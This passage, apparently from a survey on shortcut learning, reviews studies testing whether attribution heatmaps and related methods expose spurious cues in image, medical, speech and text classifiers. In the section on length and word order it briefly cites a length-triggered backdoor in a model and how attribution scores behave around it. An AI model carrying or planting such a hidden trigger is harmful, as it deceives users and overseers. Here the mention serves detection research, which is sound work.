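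The shortcut was also fairly weak. A classifier that used only the watermark would have had an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded data, while networks that used only the animals reached about 0.90, so the confounded networks' predictions could improve by using both. Heatmaps might differ more for a network whose predictions nearly always follow the watermark. The study tested only one type of network, a fairly small one, with default settings for the attribution methods.

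The result weakens cases in which the heatmap is the only evidence. It does not overturn the case of the horse photographs, because the researchers also cut out and pasted in the source tag and saw the classifier's output change.

### Better networks with worse heatmaps

False alarms can also mislead people who use heatmaps to judge whether a network will work on new data. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues expected networks that generalised well to highlight the regions a doctor would use, and tested this by training networks to ignore everything outside those regions.

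The first dataset contained artificial images with one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box in a bottom corner also revealed the class, and in the test images its position was reversed. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and scored an AUC of 0 on the test images, meaning it ranked every pair of images from different classes the wrong way round.

The researchers trained another network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses' area, so it never saw an intact box. It performed well on complete test images despite the reversed boxes, yet its heatmaps still gave attribution to the box. This is a clear false alarm, because the network could not have learned which corner went with which class. The researchers think the box may also have activated patterns the network had learned from the crosses. However, the published maps show only the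 highest-scoring half of the pixels, so the box may look more important than it was.

They then used chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the positive training images came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these proportions. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam. They compared six ways of training, including these four:

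- ordinary training
- training on images with the irrelevant areas shuffled
- ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's internal features for an image and for its shuffled copy
- GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the relevant region

Overlap in the table is the area shared by the highlighted and relevant regions, divided by their combined area. The heatmaps come from Integrated Gradients.

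| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but lowered the overlap from 0.05 to 0.02. For hearts, the network trained on shuffled images had the highest AUC but much lower overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. Someone choosing a network by its heatmaps would have picked one with a lower AUC for both diseases.

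Viviano and colleagues now doubt whether heatmaps can diagnose overfitting. The heart results give less reason for doubt than this suggests, since ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap. The pneumonia overlaps are so low for every network that the difference between 0.05 and 0.02 may mean little. The researchers also acknowledge that they used small datasets with large, artificial changes between training and testing, and that a shortcut could lie inside the relevant region.

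### How many flagged models are faulty

In the earlier example of 100 models, inspection flagged 20% of the sound ones. That rate could be much higher if attribution methods highlight watermarks and tags whether or not a model has learned to use them. Suppose an auditor inspects 1,000 models, 10% of which rely on a shortcut, and flags 80% of the faulty models and 50% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
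|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 530 flagged models are faulty, or about 15%. The auditor already knew that 10% of all the models were faulty, so a suspicious heatmap adds little. In general, if p is the share of faulty models, d the share of faulty models flagged and a the share of sound models flagged, then

share of flagged models that are faulty = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

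If the auditor flags faulty and sound models at the same rate, d and a cancel and the result is p. The inspection then provides no information, even if the auditor flags 80% or 90% of the faulty models.

A reliance test on the flagged models would help much more than a second look at the heatmaps. Suppose the test confirms 95% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the heatmaps. It would confirm 76 faulty models and about 23 sound ones, so about 77% of the confirmed models would be faulty. The 20 faulty models that the auditor never flagged would still go undetected. The test would also confirm models that use the highlighted feature as a suppressor, so the auditor should also check how often the feature appears with each label in the training data.

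## Shortcuts with no location: texture, colour and image-wide statistics

A watermark occupies a particular part of an image, so a heatmap can highlight it. Shortcuts can also be properties with no location of their own, such as the texture of fur, the brightness of a photograph or the noise of a scanner. A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not which property of that area the model used. The attribution for such a shortcut may spread over the whole image or fall on the object that a sound model would use.

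### Why a heatmap can't name a property

Suppose a classifier's score for "swan" is the average brightness of the photograph. In one photograph, a white swan with a brightness of 0.9 covers 20% of the image, and a dark lake with a brightness of 0.1 covers the rest. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.18 of this to the swan and 0.08 to the lake, so 69% of the attribution falls on the swan. An inspector would probably conclude that the classifier recognises swans. The plain gradient is equal at every pixel and would produce a blank map.

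Two models that use different properties can also produce the same heatmap. Take two neighbouring pixels with values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and a baseline of zero:

| Model | Score | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contrast: x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Many heatmaps show only the size of each score and drop the sign, so positive and negative scores of the same size look identical. Information about colour can be lost in a similar way. Attribution methods can score a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, but software often merges the three scores before drawing the heatmap.

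The glaucoma network of Sourget and colleagues is a real example of this ambiguity, because SHAP could not separate the optic disc's size from its structure.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by their shape. Many researchers had assumed they do, partly because visualisations of the networks often highlighted object parts. The test used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 network ranked "Indian elephant" first with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

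They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. To score a network or a person, they counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture is enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A patch network trained and tested on these pictures reached only 10.0%. ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust to most image distortions, though not to blur.

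Texture isn't necessarily a spurious feature, since skin texture is a real characteristic of elephants. But the result undermines a common reading of heatmaps, because a heatmap could highlight the elephant whether the network recognises the whole animal or only patches of its skin.

Later work suggests that texture bias depends on training. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 still choose texture in 70–80% of trials. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also finds that standard vision encoders mostly favour texture, but that encoders trained with language guidance shift markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based networks produced by training that imitates how human vision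 develops.

Exact comparisons between models are less certain, because the test itself has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one which recognises 80% and 20%. The result also depends on which answers are allowed. With all of ImageNet's classes available, standard convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. With only the test's own categories allowed, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages therefore rose from 16% to 40% for the same networks. People also often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. It seems well established that standard networks rely heavily on texture, but small differences in shape bias between models mean little.

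### Planted blur, hue and noise

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested whether heatmaps reveal a network's reliance on such properties. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds could not help to predict them. They then altered every positive image in one of five ways:

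- blurring the outer part of the picture
- darkening the centre
- shifting the hue in a vertical stripe
- adding random noise in a vertical stripe
- printing a small watermark

Any network that did well on new images therefore had to use the alteration. The earlier experiment with birds on sky and dogs in bamboo did not guarantee this. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures, it did well with either the background alone or the animals alone.

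Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these, the researchers measured how much of the attribution fell inside the region that the alteration could affect:

Attr% = (sum of |score| in the region) / (sum of |score| in the whole image)

The share of attribution that falls inside the altered region should be close to 100%, whatever the region's size. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image, where a uniform heatmap would get 40%. No method was consistently close to 100%, and results depended strongly on the type of alteration. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, even when the absence was the evidence for a negative label.

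The researchers also varied how visible each alteration was, such as by changing the strength of the blur or the size of the hue shift. Attribution changed consistently with visibility only for SHAP on watermarks, where more visible marks received more attribution. An auditor needs a method that highlights the less visible defects, since people can find conspicuous ones without help.

In another test, the assigned label matched the bird's original label with probability r, so the bird became useful again for predicting the label as r rose. For a nearly perfect network, Shapley values should give the altered region of the image at least 1.5 − r of the attribution, which is 100% when r = 0.5 and 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its attribution to the region fell as expected only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

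All five alterations were confined to a known region, which made the test easier than many real cases. If an alteration covers the whole image, every heatmap, even a random one, gets an Attr% of 100%. Even the background blur in the experiments on hand and knee X-rays covered a definite region.

### Lightness across the whole image

The group behind the watermark experiment on cats and dogs also tested a shortcut that covers the entire image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Instead of red, green and blue, they described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The baseline data had normal lightness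 throughout. The networks had these AUCs:

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Baseline test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.968 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| Balanced | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Baseline | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.898 |

The drop from 0.968 to 0.643 is strong evidence of a shortcut. A classifier that used only whether an image was darkened, brightened or unchanged would have an AUC of 0.875 on the confounded data. The equivalent AUC for the watermark was 0.80, so attribution methods had a stronger shortcut to detect in this experiment.

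The researchers measured the lightness channel's share of the total attribution, since a map of pixel locations would have been of little use here. For four of the five methods, the share was higher in brightened images than in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Multiplying by the input value could explain this. Lightness averaged about 1/3 in the darkened images and 2/3 in the brightened ones. If lightness has a gradient of 1 and the other two channels together contribute 1/3, lightness gets 50% of the attribution in a dark image and 67% in a bright one, even though its gradient is the same in both.

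Deconvolution was the exception. For confounded networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened images than in normal ones, while for the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. A shortcut detector should behave this way, but deconvolution barely distinguished confounded from balanced networks in the watermark experiment. The other methods' scores also reflected the shortcut to some extent, because the gap between dark and bright images was wider for confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ. However, an auditor with only one network couldn't tell that the gap was wider, having no other network to compare it with.

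### Predicting race from X-rays

Some information in medical images is so diffuse that researchers have failed to locate it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from other sources, the AUCs were above 0.9, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible. The researchers then tried to find the cue:

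| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Chest X-rays without bone-density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with the heatmap's highlighted regions covered | At least 0.67 |

In most cases, networks could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. Filtering didn't isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark, and a high-pass filter keeps edges and fine detail. Networks trained on either kind of image could still predict race, even from some high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

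The researchers describe their heatmaps as "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, so the heatmaps may have marked some of the relevant information, but plenty remained elsewhere. The network that recognised hospitals in the 2018 pneumonia study also had many cues available, since on average 35.7 of 49 image regions were enough to identify the hospital.

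These networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that medical models appear to use this ability in ways that produce different health outcomes by race, but their experiments did not test whether a diagnostic model relies on race. They also acknowledge finding no new disparities in performance.

By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately across institutions but predicted race much less well. The paper attributes what success they had with race to known confounders. This shows that a network can seem to recognise race by combining other characteristics, though it doesn't refute the X-ray result, because the images are so different.

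### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained networks to predict deliberately absurd labels from knee X-rays: whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

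The researchers attribute the predictions to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. When they tried to remove these differences, the networks learned other patterns. Some of the remaining signal may come from the patients, since a knee can show something about a person's sex and weight, and either may be related to diet.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the study's heatmaps spurious. Even an accurate heatmap of such a network would highlight parts of a knee or its surroundings, and a reader who believed the prediction could easily invent an anatomical explanation. The study's researchers caution that a network's ability to learn a variable doesn't show that a network trained for another task uses it.

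### Scanner strength

A breast MRI study shows how completely a network can depend on an image-wide property when the training data allow it. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) selected scans from 1.5 and 3 tesla scanners so that all images with tumours came from one magnetic field strength and all images without tumours came from the other.

ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but 52% on test images without it. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 99% to 55%. Networks trained on randomly selected scans from the same number of patients reached 77% and 81% on the test images. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

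The researchers could not distinguish the two kinds of scan by eye. They did not test heatmaps, but a heatmap that highlighted breast tissue would have looked reasonable. Turning the images in one class upside down produced an equally strong shortcut. There too, a network could rely on the relevant tissue but classify it by its orientation.

Other spurious correlations had much less effect. Linking tumours to ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery in the same way left test accuracy at around 70% or higher. Whether a correlation becomes a dominant shortcut therefore depends partly on how easily the network can detect the feature.

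### Background noise in clinical speech

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) removed the speech from clinical recordings and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0. Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control.

| Dataset | Prediction | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
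|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The TORGO result suggests that background noise reveals the diagnosis, especially since noise reduction lowered the score for silence. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set with 20% of them contains about three people. The depression scores are also less impressive than they look, because about 76% of the participants were not depressed and a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The two Parkinson's datasets barely support the idea that silence works as well as speech.

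Attribution had an advantage here because one set of features consisted of named acoustic measurements. For TORGO, Shapley values ranked loudness highest, and microphone placement could plausibly affect loudness. The researchers therefore set all recordings to the same overall level and repeated the classification. The score for silence did not fall (0.90 before, 0.92 after), so the classifier did not need differences in overall level. It may have switched to another cue, or used changes in loudness within each recording, which this adjustment leaves in place.

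### Methods that can name the property

Several methods can test for a property directly, but each needs something in advance:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual images | Enough images to train a generator, and the class or finding to change |
| Attribution over colour or frequency channels | Channels that separate the suspected property from others |
| Filtering | A filter that removes the property and little else |
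| A model that predicts the confounder | A label for the confounder on each training image |

Counterfactual images require the least specific idea of what the shortcut might be. DeGrave and colleagues' generative networks changed lung density and markers on COVID-19 X-rays without anyone naming those features first. *RoentMod*, a more recent tool, modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts. But a person still has to recognise what has changed, which may be impossible for a property such as magnetic field strength. Software could compare the brightness or noise of the original and altered images, but someone would have to choose what to measure.

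Changing the channels can separate models that have the same pixel heatmap. In the two-pixel example, let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be the average and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2 be half the difference. Here m is 0.4 and d is 0.2. The brightness model is 2m, so its whole score of 0.8 goes to m. The contrast model is 2d, so its whole score of 0.4 goes to d. More generally, if T is a reversible change of channels and z = T(x), the method explains

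F(T⁻¹(z))

in terms of z instead of x. The prediction stays the same. The frequency analysis of the anomaly detectors used this approach. The lightness experiment shows its main weakness, which is that a channel can receive a high score merely because its value is high.

Filtering tests reliance more directly, but a network can also fail on filtered images because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised silhouettes and edge drawings much less accurately than people did. They could not attribute this to missing texture alone, because the networks had not been trained on such pictures. They designed the cat with elephant skin to avoid this problem. Retraining on filtered images also avoids it but, as with the cropped COVID-19 X-rays, can't show what the original network used.

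Training a model to predict a confounder, such as which scanner produced a scan, can show that the images contain this information, but not that a tumour classifier uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore measures how strongly models encode a sensitive attribute and whether stronger encoding goes with less fair predictions. This requires several models that encode the attribute to different degrees.

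OSCAR's comparison of three networks can also suggest whether a shortcut has a location. For portraits, negative correlations appeared as Achara and colleagues balanced the training data, which they interpret as a sign of localised features in the face. The near-zero correlations for chest X-rays suggest a diffuse cue, possibly the shadow of breast tissue. They warn that these human explanations may not match how the networks work.

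## Shortcut words in text classifiers

Text classifiers read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so attribution methods score each token. A shortcut in a text is often a particular word, and a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a highlighted image patch.

### One scored sentence

Suppose a classifier labels a film review as positive when its total score is above 0, and the review "Dull plot, 9/10" gets these scores:

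| dull | plot | 9/10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | +2.5 | +1 |

The classifier labels the review positive because of the rating, even though the only descriptive word is negative. If the task is to judge sentiment from the prose, the rating is a shortcut.

In a neural network, each token enters as a list of numbers called an embedding, so a gradient method produces several numbers per token, which software has to condense into one score. Suppose the gradient for a token is (3, −4) and its embedding is (1, 2). The length of the gradient is 5, its average is −0.5, and gradient times input gives 3 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −5. The same token could come first in one ranking and last in another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a real case in which gradient length scored the word "eastwood" highest in a sentence and gradient times input scored it lowest.

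Attribution scores from one sentence are also a poor guide to how similar words score in other sentences. In an example from *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), SHAP gave the strongly positive word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and the function word "for" a score of −0.02. Across the dataset, however, words rated more positive than "memorable" scored 0.48 or more only 3.1% of the time, and more than a third of the function words scored outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

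### Clues that researchers found by counting words

Researchers found some of the best-known shortcuts in text data without using attribution methods. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The workers' habits left clues to the label, known as annotation artifacts. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one contradiction was that she is not taking money for them.

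Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI dataset correctly and 53.9% of MultiNLI, although always choosing the most common class would give about 35%. To find the clues, they compared how often each word appears with each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class))]

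Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the word and the class are unrelated. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but 80% of those containing "nobody" are, PMI is log(0.8 / 0.333), or about 0.88. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated contradiction. Length was also informative, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

These results show that the datasets contain clues, but not that a model that also reads the premise relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had been right. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The gap fits their conclusion that such models rely heavily on these clues, but the examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder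 for other reasons.

Ordinary test data contain few examples on which the shortcut fails. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set in which only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs combine entailment with a negation word. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain none of these nearly half the time. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) found a similar problem in a dataset of clinical sentences, where a classifier could predict labels from the hypotheses alone.

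### Newsgroup headers

Attribution helped reveal shortcut words in a classifier for posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often instead.

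"Why Should I Trust You?" says that the problem isn't evident from the raw data. That is true if you read only a few posts, but a word count like the one for the inference datasets would probably have put "Posting" near the top. LIME added evidence that the classifier used the word, because it computes its scores by deleting words and so roughly tests whether the classifier relies on them.

Readers can also approve a shortcut because the word looks relevant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separates newsgroup posts on cryptography from posts on electronics. For one post, the top words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", and the paper describes them as relevant enough to make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words may be the same kind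 of shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues found.

### Models that ignored most of the question

Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs, and found that the model treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to three question-answering systems, then edited the questions to test the suspicions this raised.

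An image question-answering system correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the dataset, most of the highest-scoring words were generic ones such as "what", "there" and "how".

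The researchers then built meaningless prefixes from high-scoring generic words and compared them with prefixes made of low-scoring words. The system's original accuracy was 61.1%.

| Prefix | Built from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| in not many words | High-scoring words | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | High-scoring words | 31.7% |
| answer this for me | Low-scoring words | 49.8% |
| tell me | Low-scoring words | 51.3% |

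"In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, so the extra length alone can't explain the difference. The combined effect of three high-scoring prefixes reduced accuracy to 19%, compared with 46.9% for three low-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the scores identified words the system depended on.

In another test, the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the system kept more than half of its accuracy. This result is less striking given that the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, because it could often guess the answer from the image. Integrated Gradients was uninformative when the system did this. It divides the change in output from a baseline among the words, and with an empty question as the baseline, the output changed little. The researchers therefore left out questions where the top answer stayed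 the same. Deleting the question could thus expose the most extreme cases of ignoring it, which attribution could not.

A system for answering questions about tables had a similar weakness. Four meaningless phrases built from trigger words lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while control phrases lowered it to 27.1%. The attributions also showed that the word "gold" made the system choose the first row when asked which nation had won the most gold medals. This gave the right answer because the table was sorted by medals. On a set of altered tables, accuracy fell to 23%.

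Attribution scores helped predict when a question-answering system would fail on passages to which earlier work had added misleading sentences. In 1,000 cases, the added sentence failed to fool the system 63% of the time if it lacked a noun or adjective from the question with a high attribution score, compared with 40% otherwise. All three systems are very old, and these error rates don't describe current language models.

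### Planting shortcut tokens

To compare methods, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts, as other researchers had done with images. They used three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens that the data didn't contain, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the label according to one of three rules:

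- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

In a shorter account of the study, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1. For the two-token rules, the researchers also put one of the special tokens into some of the ordinary texts, so the model had to learn the combination rather than treat any unfamiliar token as a signal.

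The modified texts added 20% to each dataset. The researchers tested each model on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the fault.

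The main measure, precision@k, is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over all texts, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For example, if a two-token shortcut includes "zeroa" but not "charming", and these two words have the highest scores, precision is 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranked list of tokens a reader must go to find every shortcut token.

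The researchers tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token. These are the precisions on the short film-review sentences:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
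| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Gradient times input worked much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A method with a perfect score on single tokens could still do poorly on pairs, especially in long texts. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens in full film reviews but 0.35 for a token in context.

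The baseline used for Integrated Gradients mattered as much as the choice of method. The table shows results with mask or unknown-word tokens as the baseline. For BERT and the ordered pair, switching to padding tokens lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for checking whether BERT has learned a simple combination of words. They base this on a single training run per model, and their precision measure covers detection but not false alarms in models that haven't learned the shortcut. An inspector would also recognise "zeroa" as irrelevant at once, as with the planted coughs.

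### Length, word order and overlap

Some shortcuts in text don't depend on any particular word. If a model counts words, each word contributes equally, so none stands out. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that attribution scores for a backdoor triggered by input length rose around and after the length limit, whereas scores for an ordinary trigger word concentrated on that word.

Reliance on word overlap between two sentences is even harder to detect. A model that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise would wrongly decide that "doctors paid lawyers" entails "lawyers paid doctors". Deleting any premise word changes the answer, but deleting a hypothesis word doesn't, because the remaining hypothesis words still appear in the premise. An attribution method based on deleting single words would therefore highlight the whole premise and none of the hypothesis.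 A reader couldn't tell from this that the model compares the sentences word by word and ignores word order.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for such shortcuts in the training data. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for more or less:

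influence = ∇L_test · H⁻¹ ∇L_train

The loss gradients are the same ones that Bacha and George compared in their experiment with sheep. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A positive influence means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

The researchers checked this estimate by retraining BERT without the 10% of examples that had the highest influence. Its confidence fell by 11.6% on inference and 6.0% on sentiment. Removing random examples had much smaller effects. For sentiment, training examples that shared a test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence. For inference, they tended to have less, so token scores and influential examples can lead to very different explanations.

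The researchers then examined predictions on HANS, a set of test pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise but only half the premises entail the hypothesis. The most influential training pairs also had high word overlap. To measure this, they fitted a curve to overlap and influence, whose coefficient is high when overlap is concentrated among the most influential pairs. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for ordinary ones.

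This suggests that overlap matters, but the coefficient was nearly the same whether or not the model gave the answer the shortcut predicts, "entailment". The method may partly retrieve training pairs that resemble the test pair. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artifact in influential examples isn't enough evidence that the model used it. The method was also slow, taking about 10 minutes per test input with 10,000 training examples.

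### Highlighting words in the training examples

An influential training example can be long, so a reader still has to guess which part of it mattered. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) therefore scored the individual tokens in these examples.

The first test used film reviews that mention a numerical rating. Replacing each rating with an extreme one that contradicted the review's label flipped 38% of BERT's predictions, which confirmed that the model relied on the ratings. Integrated Gradients on the test review put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens in 78% of cases. The combined methods did so in 48% to 99%, depending on how the researchers chose and summarised the training examples. Someone who didn't know about the ratings could therefore easily have picked a poor combination. For the overlap shortcut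 in HANS, the top training token appeared in both sentences in 38% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a random token.

The researchers also found two previously unreported faults. In a model that detects hateful and offensive tweets, token scores and the combined method highlighted punctuation and common words. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions on tweets that contained it, and masking "you" flipped 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The model clearly relied on these words, but "you" may not be a spurious cue, since insults are often addressed to someone.

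The other fault better illustrates what token scores miss. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential training examples for some errors shared the test question's wording, "Is X the same as Y?". The researchers rephrased such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. Rephrasing them as "Is X and Y the same?" should change nothing, yet 10% of the predictions flipped. The model therefore handled the meaning of these questions poorly, although their wording was not correlated with either answer.

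Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the main difficulty is building a validation set that exposes the fault. For the film ratings and HANS, they chose only test examples that contained the known artifact.

### Removing features by hand

Once people can see what a classifier responds to, they can try to repair it. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained networks whose final layer combines 30 learned features. For each feature, they used LRP to find the training phrases that activated it and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud was relevant to. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers disabled that feature and retrained the final layer.

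The researchers tried this on networks trained on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, which had learned names such as Keith and Schneider. After they disabled about 14 of the 30 features, the F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. The gain on web pages supports the repair, though disabling the same number of random features would have shown how much the workers' choices mattered.

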